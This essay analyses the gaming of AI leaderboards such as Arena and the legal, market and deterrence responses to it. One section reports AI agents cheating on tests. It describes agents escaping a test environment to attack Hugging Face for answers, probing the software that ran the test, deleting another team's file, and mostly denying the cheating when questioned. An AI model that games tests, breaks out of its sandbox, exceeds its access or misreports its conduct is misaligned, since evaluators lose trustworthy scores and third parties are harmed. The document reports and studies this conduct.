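If two companies have equally good models, one that enters its model twice raises its chance of ranking first from one half to two thirds. With ten companies, entering a model five times raises that chance from 10% to 36%. More votes would not remove this advantage while the models remain exactly equal. When one model is better, more votes make its lead certain, and copies of the others no longer help.

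The team then simulated the strategy on Arena's boards as they stood on 1 January 2026. They treated the published scores as the models' true strengths, generated artificial votes and added up to five copies of one model at a time. Some models rose seven places or more with a single extra copy. The largest gains came on specialised boards such as coding and expert prompts, where each pair of models averaged fewer than 30 votes and many models had similar scores.

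Gains were much smaller on the text board, which is used to settle the bets, and they mostly disappeared for the very best models. But counting places understates the benefit at the top, because a runner-up can rise only one place, and a better chance of doing so could be worth a great deal to a company or a bettor.

### Making a company choose its best model first

Hays and colleagues propose a method called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each company submits an order of preference among its own models. Arena would estimate the scores as it does now, then lower any model's score that exceeded the score of a model the same company had ranked above it:

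$$\check{R}_j = \min\{\hat{R}_k : k = j \text{ or the company ranks } k \text{ above } j\}$$

Suppose a company enters a model and a copy, and must name one of them first, before it knows their scores. It names the original. If the original scores 1,500 and the copy 1,520, the copy's score is lowered to 1,500. If the original scores 1,520 and the copy 1,500, neither score changes. In both cases the company's best score is the original's, so it gains nothing if the copy gets lucky.

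A court would need evidence of which models were copies and why the company had entered them before it could punish anyone, but Arena would not have to find out either.

The main theorem is that, with enough models and votes per pair, a company does almost as well by entering each distinct model once as by entering any other number of copies, whatever order it submits. The possible gain from copying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*s*. A second result is that the correction never increases the largest error in the scores if companies rank their models correctly.

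Companies may have a reason to rank their models incorrectly. Consider one with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one that could win the board for open models. If it ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model drags the open one down as well. The company would rather name the open model first. Hays and colleagues offer two repairs:

- Arena could apply the correction separately on each board, where the closed model could no longer affect the open one. Honest ranking is then the best policy for a company that enters each model once, but two models could appear in different orders on different boards.
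- Arena could apply it only to models whose confidence intervals overlap. Once voters had clearly separated two models, the company's own ranking would stop mattering.

In simulations on the same data, extra copies gained almost nothing on average under the new method, although a few models still rose about two places. The method's rankings were also closer to the true order on all six boards tested. This advantage held even when companies ranked their own models fairly inaccurately, and disappeared only when their errors became very large.

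The proofs assume that all models arrive at once, whereas companies release them one after another. A company could enter a copy, see its score, enter another and rank it above the first, and continue until one got a lucky score. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this. The method also does not address forged votes.

It also wouldn't stop private testing, which Hays and colleagues consider useful because it helps a company learn which of its models is best. But they attach the condition that the public score use only votes collected after release. Arena's current policy doesn't meet this condition. Under it, Arena labels a privately tested score as preliminary but doesn't promise to discard the votes collected before release. Nor does Arena ask companies to rank their own models under the policy.

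### Changing the bets

Exchanges can make rigging less profitable by changing their contracts. A bettor who raises a contract's chance of paying from *p*₀ to *p*₁ gains, on average,

$$N(p_1 - p_0) - C$$

dollars, where *N* is the number of one-dollar contracts, bought at a price of *p*₀, and *C* is the cost of the attack. Castle gives the example of a campaign that raises the chance from 20% to 70%. If it cost $99,000, the higher of Huang and colleagues' estimates, the bettor would need more than 198,000 contracts to profit.

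A limit of 100,000 contracts per trader would make that attack lose money. Castle recommends such limits, set in proportion to the likely cost of an attack. They would be hard to set, because nobody outside Arena knows what an attack costs today, and an attacker can reuse the same fake accounts for several bets. A bettor could also split a position between Kalshi and Polymarket's offshore site.

Castle's other main proposal is to delay settlement while the source may still be checking for fraud. In the Spotify case, a two-day delay would have let Kalshi learn that the streams were fake. Kalshi has chosen the opposite rule for its contract on another AI benchmark, LiveBench, a coding test whose operators regularly rewrite the questions. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that the contract pays on the scores at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026 and ignores later revisions.

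With a firm deadline, winners get their money promptly and losers have no reason to press the operator for a correction. If a clause cancelled bets on manipulated results, someone holding losing contracts could cast obvious fake votes for the leader to get the bet cancelled. Somebody would also have to decide whether manipulation had occurred. Castle suggests that exchanges consult the source on large markets, but the bets would then depend on Arena's records, and Arena never agreed to referee them.

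Another remedy would be to borrow the dead-heat rule from horse racing, which splits the payout among tied winners. On 18 November 2026, three models had rank spreads that included first place, so a contract on each would have paid a third of a dollar. Swapping the top two with a few hundred forged votes would not have changed those payouts. An attacker would then aim to push a rival out of the tie. That usually takes more votes, but forged votes also shrink the margins of error that define a tie.

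### The sceptics of a legal ban

Some scholars doubt that the law should ban manipulation even in finance. Daniel Fischel and David Ross made the best-known case against a ban in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?* (1991). They argued that nobody can define manipulation objectively when the trades are real. A manipulator buys shares from a willing seller at the market price, as an investor does, and only the intention differs. A ban based on intention may punish or deter useful trading.

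Fischel and Ross also thought that manipulation by real trades usually deters itself because it loses money. Suppose a trader's purchases push a share from $20 to $21, at an average price of $20.50. When the trader sells, the price falls back, and the average sale also brings about $20.50. The trader makes no profit and still has to pay commissions. They would have left such trades alone and treated fictitious trades, such as wash trades, as a kind of fraud.

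Fischel and Ross's distinction would separate bot votes on Arena from private testing. Bot votes resemble fictitious trades, so the argument gives no reason to tolerate them. Privately tested variants are real models that win real votes, and the operator can remove most of their unfair advantage by changing its rules.

In *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (2018), Merritt Fox, Lawrence Glosten and Gabriel Rauterberg replied that a manipulator's sales do not always lower the price as much as the earlier purchases raised it. If other traders think that buyers currently know more than sellers, purchases move the price further than sales do, and the manipulator can profit from the difference. A trader may also have an outside interest, such as a contract that pays if the share closes above five dollars, and can gain more from it than they lose on the shares. Fox and colleagues concluded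 that both kinds of trading can be profitable and harm other investors, and that the law has good reason to prohibit them.

Their second point is even stronger for leaderboards. A person who rigs votes never has to sell them back, and nearly always hopes to profit elsewhere, from sales or a bet, so the self-deterrence argument mostly fails. Fischel and Ross's point about definition is still a good objection to a ban on private testing, since a company that picks its luckiest variant does much the same things as one that honestly looks for its best variant.

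### Whether the votes deserve protection

Some critics blame the measure itself. Surge AI, a company that sells human-made data for training and evaluating models, argues that casual voters skim two answers and choose the longer or more heavily formatted one. Its staff examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the voter chose an answer that wrongly treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

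If Surge AI is right, the ranking is already misleading, and punishing people who distort it would protect a flawed measure. Meta's tuned version of Maverick would then be a result of that flaw rather than its cause.

Surge AI has a commercial reason to criticise Arena. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Angelopoulos told TechCrunch the two companies compete "for the same dollar". Surge AI's essay doesn't explain how the company chose the 500 votes, and Surge AI counts every disagreement as the voter's error, even though two careful readers can prefer different answers. Chiang and colleagues found much better agreement between the crowd and experts. Arena's default board also adjusts for length and formatting, though Surge AI dismisses such corrections as patches on bad data. The essay is good evidence that some voters reward false answers, but weak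 evidence of how many do.

A different measure would have its own weaknesses. Willison reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has suggested looking at OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models and ranks the models by use. Use is harder to fake than a free vote when each request costs money. But a company could buy its own model's answers and get most of the money back, which is very close to a wash trade.

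### Companies that pay for their own ranking

Leaving the matter to operators means trusting Arena to act against its own customers. Its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months, up from $30 million in December 2025. Customers pay for what they use, according to The Next Web, so a laboratory that disliked a ruling could cut its spending at once.

None of the ranked companies is among Arena's named shareholders. Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) lists venture capital funds and the University of California's investment arm. In October 2026 Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). But some of these funds have stakes in ranked companies. Khosla Ventures was an early investor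 in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025.

Arena also has a strong reason to stay honest, because laboratories would pay much less for a ranking that nobody believed. Its *$100M in eight months* describes the company as independent. Its quick, public response to the Maverick case embarrassed a large customer. But Arena has kept the private testing that its customers value, and its current policy allows unreleased models in up to 80% of battles. It faces little competitive pressure, since its only direct rival, Yupp, closed in March 2026.

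Exchanges have a similar conflict of interest, and the law does not let them regulate themselves without oversight. American stock exchanges write and enforce their own rules, but the SEC must approve most changes and can punish an exchange that fails to enforce them. Kalshi also has a legal duty to police its markets. Nobody outside Arena approves its policy, and the policy's strongest penalty is removing a model from the leaderboard until it is retested.

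Even supervised self-regulation has failed badly. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted certain prices for many popular shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The dealers' own association was responsible for policing them. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had neglected this job and let the dealers influence it too much. The association agreed to spend $100 million more on enforcement over five years.

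Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because outsiders had access to the dealers' quotes. Arena promised similar openness in its May 2025 policy, which said it would publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July of that year. According to its FAQ, Arena now offers researchers only "a portion" of its voting data, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it enforces its rules against the companies that pay it.

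## Whether a score can be artificial and intent can be proved

A court applying the four-part test from *In re Cox* would have to decide whether a leaderboard score was artificial and whether anyone intended to make it so. Arena can change how it counts votes without deciding either. Rule 180.1 does not require an artificial price (Skadden, 2017), but it does require deception, and a company that tests 27 variants with Arena's permission may not deceive anyone. Applying manipulation law to conduct that isn't deceptive would therefore require a definition of an artificial score.

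### How courts recognise an artificial price

In *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018), the CFTC accused Don Wilson and his trading firm, DRW, of manipulating a little-traded interest rate future in 2011. The clearinghouse, which handled payments between buyers and sellers, could base each day's settlement price on bids made shortly before the close. The losing side of a future pays the winning side every day, and DRW held contracts that brought it cash whenever the settlement price rose. Shortly before the close, DRW bid above the going rate for ordinary interest rate swaps.

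DRW replied that the future was worth more than an ordinary swap. When interest rates rose, DRW received cash that it could invest at the higher rates, and when they fell, it could borrow the cash it had to pay out at the lower rates. Other traders had overlooked this advantage. Judge Richard Sullivan found that DRW was willing to trade at the prices it bid and believed the contract was worth still more.

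The CFTC argued that a price is artificial if someone bids in order to move it. This is circular because it uses the trader's intent to prove that the price is artificial, while the test treats the two as separate elements. According to *The CFTC and Market Manipulation* (2018), the judge called the agency's case "tautological" and concluded that pushing a price towards its true value is not manipulation. The commentary also suggests that the ruling made an artificial price harder to prove.

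The CFTC had won an earlier case, the Second Circuit's *DiPlacido v. CFTC* (2009), usually counted as its only victory in a contested manipulation case in its first 35 years. Anthony DiPlacido, who traded electricity futures, moved the settlement price on certain days by buying for more than he needed to pay, or selling for less than he could have got, in the two minutes at the close. His trades in those minutes averaged 14% of a full day's volume. The judges accepted testimony about his needlessly bad prices as evidence that the settlement prices were artificial. DiPlacido complained, as DRW later would, that the CFTC had collapsed its four elements into one. The court rejected this argument partly because the CFTC also had recordings of his telephone calls.

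Both courts looked at what had gone into the price, without working out what the right price would have been. The bids in DRW's case were honest, and the trades in DiPlacido's made no commercial sense. A commissioner's opinion in *In re Indiana Farm Bureau* (1982) had recommended this approach of paying more attention to the factors behind a price than to the price itself. The DRW decision came from a trial judge and the DiPlacido decision is an order without precedential effect, so neither binds other courts. But the approach suits a leaderboard, where nobody knows the right score and the operator has a record of every vote.

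If the CFTC brought such a case over Arena today, the price at issue would be that of an event contract, and the score would matter because it determines the payout. Bettors who sued for themselves might have an extra problem because Arena's score comes from a formula. In *Vitanza v. Board of Trade*, a 2002 decision that the Second Circuit has distinguished, private plaintiffs failed because the exchange had calculated its settlement price with an arithmetical formula instead of taking it from trades.

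A vote-rigger might also argue that Arena caused the false rank by choosing to count the votes. DRW made a similar argument, since the clearinghouse could choose whether to use its bids, but Bracewell's *Court Clarifies Standard For CFTC Price-Based Manipulation Charge* reports that the court refused to end the case on that ground. A jury might find that the clearinghouse usually based prices on DRW's bids and that DRW could have predicted this. Arena's filters make the outcome less predictable, but a rigger whose votes got through them would find it hard to blame Arena.

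### Three baselines for an honest score

Even a court that concentrates on the votes needs to estimate how far they moved the score. The most natural baseline is the model's true ability. That baseline works fairly well for a test with an answer key, because an examiner can write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the model does worse on them.

Small tests make the comparison weak, however. Epoch AI could compare a model's results on the 50 FrontierMath problems it reserved with results on the other 250 that OpenAI owns. If the model could solve a quarter of each set without having seen the solutions, the gap would have to exceed about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. A smaller benefit from seeing the solutions could easily go unnoticed.

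On Arena, a model's true ability is a poor baseline for judging whether its score is artificial. Carbon's two published scores differed by about 12 points, apparently because one corrected for style, and no experiment could show which was closer to the model's real quality. The baseline would also give vote-riggers a defence. An employee who thought voters underrated the company's model could forge votes until it reached the rank the employee thought it deserved, then argue, like DRW, that the ranking had become more accurate. But DRW took a risk with every bid, since another trader could have accepted it. A forged vote puts nothing at risk and doesn't record anyone's judgement of the answers.

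A better baseline for vote-rigging is the score that honest voters would have given under Arena's published rules. Arena can estimate it by removing the suspect votes and recalculating. It would need the account, network address and time behind each vote, and it might remove some honest votes by mistake. To check whether such mistakes affect the result, it could repeat the calculation with stricter and looser definitions of a suspect vote. If the same model came first each time, the mistakes would not matter to anyone who had bet on first place.

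This baseline is harder to apply to private variants. All the votes on the highest-scoring of 27 variants come from honest voters, so in one sense its score is honest. But if the honest score means a variant's average over many repeated trials, a variant that wins by luck scores above it. When the 27 variants are equally good and each has 3,000 votes, the winner exceeds its honest score by 12.7 points on average.

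Votes cast after release would gradually expose the excess, but they might never prove it. By Singh and colleagues' formula, the difference between a score based on 3,000 private votes and one based on 17,000 later votes has a standard error of

$$347.4\sqrt{\frac{1}{3000}+\frac{1}{17000}} \approx 6.9$$

points. A drop would have to reach about 13.5 points to pass the usual 95% threshold, so a typical drop of 12.7 would fall short. Luck can therefore put a model in first place and still be too small to prove in a single case. A regulator might find a pattern across many releases.

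The score of the released product is the easiest baseline to use, because Arena only has to let people vote on the version that customers can get. When it did so with Maverick, the released version placed 35th, while the version tested earlier had placed second, a gap far too large to be due to chance. This baseline can't be used to detect forged votes, though, because those votes may be for the released model itself.

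| Conduct | Most useful baseline | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fake votes, as in the Reddit claim | Score from honest votes | Arena's vote log, with accounts, addresses and times |
| Meta's tuned Maverick | Score of the released product | Votes on the downloadable version, which Arena has collected |
| Publishing the best of many variants | Score from honest votes, averaged over repeated trials | Number of variants, how much they differed, and votes from before and after release |
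| Leaked questions, as with BIG-bench | True ability | Results on new questions of equal difficulty |
| OpenAI's access to FrontierMath | True ability | Results on problems that OpenAI has never had |
| A model that cheats during a test | True ability | A full record of what the model did in each run |

### Purpose, recklessness or neither

DRW wanted a higher settlement price and profited from it, but did not intend to create an artificial price. Every company on Arena likewise wants a higher rank. Zuckerberg said that his team could easily produce a Maverick variant that ranked near the top, which shows that Meta knew how to win votes, but not that it wanted the public to credit the downloadable model with that rank.

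The outcome of such a case can depend on the standard of intent. Suppose a company enters one version of a model on Arena and releases another. If the law requires specific intent, the accuser has to prove that staff wanted the released model to get credit for a rank it had not earned. If recklessness is enough, the accuser can instead show that staff ignored an obvious warning, such as much worse results for the released version in their own tests. Under strict liability, the company would be liable even if an engineer had uploaded the wrong file by accident.

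Strict liability would be reasonable for a duty to disclose which version earned the score, because a company can easily check which version it was and the penalty for an honest mistake could be just a published correction. Section 11 of the Securities Act already goes further for companies that sell shares to the public.

Voters should be liable only if they acted with the purpose of manipulating the rankings. Chiang and colleagues' check for malicious users flagged 30% to 40% of normal users, who could not easily prove that an unusual preference was sincere. A recklessness standard would also catch visitors who click without reading. Their votes do distort rankings, but Arena can discount those votes without anyone prosecuting the visitors.

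### Real trades and sincere votes

Intent matters most when nothing else about the conduct is objectionable. Fletcher (2019), in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, a summary of her 2018 *Duke Law Journal* article, examines what she calls open-market manipulation, in which a trader distorts a price through real trades that are lawful on their face. Her examples include marking the close and aggressive short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and buys them back at a lower price. *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (2021) quotes the economists Kyle and Viswanathan, who say that a legal and an illegal scheme may differ "only perhaps in private information in the mind of the perpetrator". Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Naked Open Market Manipulation and Its Effects*, report that academics do not even agree that manipulation is possible in principle.

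The leaderboard counterpart is a model tuned to please voters. People who choose its long, cheerful answers really do prefer them, just as DiPlacido's trades really did change who owned the contracts. Any bad purpose would be the company's, and the company casts no votes. Its staff could also have trained the model the same way because they thought customers would enjoy its answers.

Fletcher thinks regulators have relied too much on intent, because a trader's bad motive does not explain how an ordinary trade harms anyone. She would require proof of both intent and harm, either to the market's efficiency (its ability to find an accurate price) or to its integrity (which she defines as the absence of unjust transfers of wealth). She lists three conditions that may point to a distorted price: one trader dominates the market, the price swings sharply, or few people are trading.

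Her test helps with tuned models because it separates two cases in which the company's motive is the same. If the company releases the model that won, customers get what voters liked, and the ranking is still useful to them. Some harm is possible if style misled the voters, but rivals are free to tune their models too. If the company releases a different model, the ranking misleads customers about what they can get. Harm therefore depends mostly on the released product, which is also the easiest baseline to measure.

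Fletcher's three conditions are less useful. Hardly anyone else was trading DRW's contract, so the conditions would have cast suspicion on DRW, which the court cleared. On Arena they would flag almost every new model, because new models have few votes and their scores move quickly. She presents the conditions as reasons to investigate further, and an investigator would still need a baseline to prove that a score was wrong.

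### Records that could show purpose

Messages are the most direct evidence of intent. DiPlacido told a man named Livingston to use the code words "don't be shy" instead of asking openly for trades at bad prices. The judges thought this suggested that DiPlacido knew his conduct was wrong. Meta put "Experimental" in the name of its Arena entry, which is evidence against such knowledge, although it did not make clear to customers how the entry differed from the released model. Even explicit messages may not be enough to prove a case. The LIBOR traders in *Connolly* wrote openly about what they wanted and still won their appeal.

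Arena's logs could expose a vote-rigger even without messages. An honest visitor cannot see which models are competing and so should vote about equally often whichever pair appears. Huang and colleagues simulated an attacker who voted only when the target model seemed to be present. That attacker abandoned more than 98% of battles while lifting the runner-up to first place. An account that nearly always votes when one particular model appears, and almost never otherwise, must have some way of recognising it. Min and colleagues' attacker votes in every battle and would not leave this pattern.

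Investigators can tell from the number of variants that a company was searching for something, and training records would help them tell what. There is little reason to enter the same model under two code names except to get a second chance at a lucky score or to test Arena itself, as Cohere's researchers did. But if 27 variants used different data or training methods, the company can plausibly say that it was looking for the best one. Investigators could also check whether the company decided in advance how many variants to test or stopped once one scored well.

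Timing can support other evidence. If an account buys contracts on a model, a burst of votes for that model follows, and the votes stop when the market settles, an innocent explanation is unlikely. The timing of private tests shows much less, since every company tests its models before a launch.

Arena holds the vote logs, but it cannot compel a company to produce its messages or training records. The CFTC can subpoena both, which gives legal enforcement an advantage over leaderboard rules, but only where the agency has authority over the conduct.

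### When the model cheats by itself

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It can dishonestly raise its own test score by passing a task's automatic check without doing what the task requires, which researchers call reward hacking. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers to a cybersecurity test.

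Cheating is common enough to affect scores. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks that involved finding a hidden piece of text. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that each model had 475 runs and broke the rules in between 7.8% and 14.1% of them. Some searched the web for the answer or probed the software that ran the test. When the testers asked the models about the cheating afterwards, less than half of the answers acknowledged wrongdoing, so a lab cannot rely on asking a model whether it cheated.

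The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a safety-testing start-up, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. By early December 2026 it had published results for 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Eastmoney gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8% (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026).

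These rates do not show by how much any leaderboard score is too high. If *s* is the published share of tasks passed, *h* the share of all runs that passed by cheating, and *q* the chance that the model would have solved those same tasks honestly, the honest score is

$$s - h(1-q)$$

If a model passes 70% of tasks, 10 points of that come from cheating, and it could have solved two-fifths of the cheated tasks properly, its honest score is 64%. Gray Swan's rates cannot be used for *h*, because they come from its own private scenarios and cover conduct that would not always produce a false pass. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent freed disk space by deleting a file another team was using.

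Perhaps nobody intended the cheating, and the law cannot treat the agent as a defendant. The lab's liability would therefore depend on what its staff knew when they published the score. If they had seen the cheating in the records and still presented the score as honest work, they acted knowingly, and nobody would need to argue about recklessness. Under the FTC Act, a misleading score could be deceptive even if the staff had known nothing.

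The harder case is a lab that knows its model often cheats but does not check the runs behind a particular score. A lab whose model had a 62.8% cheating rate in outside tests would come close to meeting the CFTC's definition of recklessness if it published an unusually high score without checking the runs, because it could hardly be unaware of the problem. At a rate of 0.8%, it would not. The score's date also matters because Gray Swan launched its tracker only in December 2026, although labs already had a warning from the British results in July.

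Checking is also becoming easier, so failing to check is harder to excuse. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable shortcuts to a leading test of coding and command-line tasks, so that software can identify models that take them. This should be more reliable than asking people or another model to judge every run. A lab would still have to look for shortcuts that the test's designers had not planted.

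How a lab set up its agents could also be evidence. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A lab that gave such instructions, or left accepted cheats where other agents could read them, would have had good reason to expect false passes. It could avoid most of the legal risk by counting every detected cheat as a failure and publishing the number of cheats.

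### The incidents against the four elements

The table below applies the *Cox* elements to the main incidents, treating the score or chart position as if it were the price. It includes the Spotify case for comparison because Spotify confirmed that the streams were fake.

| Incident | Influence | Artificiality | Causation | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit user's claim to have rigged Arena, 2025 | Unknown: Arena may have filtered out the votes | Unknown: nobody has published the score without them | Unknown: the favoured model might have won anyway | Unknown: the user reportedly admitted it, but nobody has verified the claim |
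| Fake Spotify streams, 2026 | Met: the streams counted towards the chart | Met: Spotify removed about 500,000 as fake | Met: the song fell from first to fourth without them | Unknown: nobody has publicly identified who ran the bots |
| Meta's tuned Maverick, 2025 | Met: Meta chose the version that voters saw | Met, against the released product: it ranked 35th, not second | Met: Meta entered one version and released another | Unknown: Meta wanted a high rank, but partly disclosed the difference |
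| Meta's 27 private variants, 2025 | Met: Meta could choose which score became public | Unknown: outsiders can't separate luck from quality | Unknown: choosing the best may have added little luck | Unknown: Meta may have been looking for its best model |
| BIG-bench data in GPT-4's training, 2023 | Met: seeing test questions can raise a score | Not met: OpenAI left the test out of its published results | Not met: there was no published score to distort | Not met: OpenAI reported an accident, and nothing suggests otherwise |
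| OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, 2024 | Met: OpenAI had problems and solutions | Unknown: this needs results on problems it never had | Unknown: nobody has shown that it used the access to raise its score | Unknown: paying for the test does not prove a plan to cheat |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Unknown: the agents sought answers, but may not have gained any passes | Unknown: no published score is known to include the cheating | Unknown: this depends on whether any cheated run counted | Not met: no person is known to have told the agents to cheat |

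## Whether legal penalties would deter gaming

Nobody has publicly proved an intent to manipulate in any of these incidents, and someone who expects to escape in the same way has little reason to fear a penalty. The usual economic account of deterrence, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, assumes that a person weighs the gain from an offence against the risk. A penalty deters the offence if

$$qF > G$$

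where *q* is the chance of punishment, *F* the size of the penalty and *G* the expected gain. If the chance of punishment halves, the penalty has to double.

### What a bettor and a lab stand to gain

Suppose a bettor finds 5,000 contracts on the runner-up for sale at each price from 20 to 29 cents. The bettor buys all 50,000 for $12,250, then casts enough fake votes to raise the model's chance of finishing first from 20% to 70%. At $1 per winning contract, the expected payout is $35,000. If the attack costs $440, Huang and colleagues' estimate for an undefended site, the expected gain is about $22,300. If it costs $99,000, their higher figure, the bettor would lose money even without a legal penalty.

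Santos gave up his profit and paid the same amount again. On those terms, the bettor would owe $75,500 after a win and nothing after a loss, an average of $52,850. That would deter the bettor only if the chance of punishment were above 42%. The maximum criminal fine of $1 million would lower that threshold to about 2%, but few people who rig votes for $22,300 could pay it, so prison is the larger threat to them.

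Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what first place on launch day is worth to a lab. This example assumes it brings $10 million in extra profit. The chance of punishment depends on how the lab games the leaderboard. Users quickly noticed that Meta's Arena model behaved differently from the one they had downloaded. The benefit of picking the luckiest variant, however, can be too small to prove. The chances below are assumptions that reflect this difference, and the last row also assumes a law that forbids the conduct.

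| Conduct | Expected gain | Assumed chance of punishment | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bettor rigs votes | $22,300 | 10% | $223,000 |
| Lab enters one model and releases another | $10 million | 90% | $11 million |
| Lab casts fake votes | $10 million | 20% | $50 million |
| Lab publishes the luckiest of many variants | $10 million | 5% | $200 million |

Present penalties often fall short of these figures. On the Santos terms, the bettor's penalty would average about a quarter of the amount needed, although the maximum criminal fine would be more than enough. The FTC's reviews rule might allow a penalty of $36.9 million for 696 fake votes, but the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim about which model it entered. Bad publicity makes up some of the difference, since a lab that gets caught also loses customers' trust. But publicity, like a fine, depends on someone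 discovering the gaming, and it may come after the launch has brought in the sales.

### Why trading volume overstates the prize

This example's assumption of 50,000 contracts is generous. Kalshi's leaderboard markets traded only about 100,000 contracts in all of October 2026. Polymarket's volume was far larger, but volume is a poor measure of what one person can win. If two traders pass the same contract back and forth ten times, they add ten contracts to the volume, but only one pays out. Open interest (contracts still outstanding) is a better upper limit, because every dollar a winner collects comes from someone holding the other side. In the Spotify case, open interest in the winning song was a little over $70,000, although people had reportedly traded about $3 million across the whole market.

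A large buyer also pushes up the price. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) examined the order books (lists of open offers to buy or sell) of 600 Polymarket markets. In the typical market, the best price level held only 13.6% of the orders at the ten best levels, so anyone who wants a big position soon has to accept worse prices. Most of these markets concerned cryptocurrency or sport. Dubach gives no separate figures for AI contracts, so the depth of the leaderboard markets and the most a bettor could make from them remain unknown.

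### Fake volume on crypto exchanges

The largest comparison of supervised and unsupervised venues is of cryptocurrency exchanges, which were also trying to climb a public ranking. CoinMarketCap, a website that sends exchanges much of their traffic, ranked them almost entirely by the trading volume they reported, so an exchange could move up by inventing trades.

Cong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, analysed 448 million trades made between July and November 2019 on 29 exchanges. Three held a licence from New York's financial regulator and 26 did not. The team first checked the leading digits of the trade sizes against Benford's law, which describes many naturally occurring sets of numbers. It gives the chance that a number starts with the digit *d* as

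$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

so about 30% of genuine trades should start with a 1. People also like round amounts. On the licensed exchange Bitstamp, 16.4% of Bitcoin trades between 0.015 and 0.025 were for exactly 0.02, while no unrounded size in that range accounted for more than 2.5%. A third test looked at how quickly very large trades become rare. The licensed exchanges showed the expected patterns, and many of the others did not.

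To estimate how much volume was fake, the team measured the usual ratio of unrounded to round trades on the licensed exchanges. Bots that invent trades tend to use random sizes, so the team counted any excess of unrounded trades elsewhere as wash trading. By this measure, wash trading made up 53% of volume on the ten unlicensed exchanges with the most web traffic and about 82% on the other 16. The method assumes that the licensed exchanges are honest, but when the team used two of them to estimate the third, the fake share averaged less than 5%.

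The gap is very large, but Cong and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused it. Licensed exchanges may have feared punishment, or the exchanges that applied for licences may never have meant to cheat. Besides the threat of a fine, the licence required exchanges to give the regulator the amount, date and precise time of every transaction. A law that punished leaderboard gaming without giving anyone access to Arena's records would leave out the more useful part of that system. Supervision did not guarantee honesty either. *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, notes that Coinbase, one of the three licensed exchanges, had paid a fine over wash trading some years before.

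Much of the evidence suggests that the crypto exchanges faked trades themselves or paid customers to do it, so the cheaters controlled the trading records. On Arena, by contrast, the operator holds the records, and the companies it ranks can't alter them. CoinMarketCap and a rival site eventually changed their formulas to filter out fake volume. Supporters of leaving the matter to operators would expect this remedy to work.

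### Wash trades on Polymarket

Polymarket's original site is also unlicensed, but its trades are on a public blockchain, so outsiders can look for the same behaviour there. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known estimate. It looks for groups of accounts that trade mostly with one another, and estimates that suspicious trading peaked at nearly 60% of volume in December 2024. According to Fortune (2025), the Columbia University researchers behind the estimate stress that it is not definitive.

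Their method gives each account a starting score, *x*⁰, equal to the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed its position. It then repeatedly updates all the scores by

$$x \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^0 + Bx\right)$$

where *B* records how much of each account's trading was with each other account. An account ends up with a high score if it closes its own positions and deals mainly with others that do the same. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied this method to Polymarket bets on when an event would happen and flagged 13.8% of the shares traded.

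Other measurements vary widely because they count different things. Fortune (2024) reported that Chaos Labs, a crypto risk firm, attributed about a third of the volume in Polymarket's presidential election market to likely wash trading. Dubach counted only accounts that traded with themselves or quickly reversed a trade with the same partner, and found a median of 1% per market and a maximum of 22%. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) flagged the 17.7% of wallets that dealt with very few partners, but these accounted for only 3.9% of the money spent.

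Even the lower figures are well above zero, which fits the idea that wash trading is common where few people expect punishment. But Kalshi does not publish its customers' identities, so outsiders cannot run the same tests on a licensed prediction market. Kalshi (2026) has denied rumours of wash trading in its perpetual futures, but these are a separate product, and Kalshi has an interest in denying the rumours.

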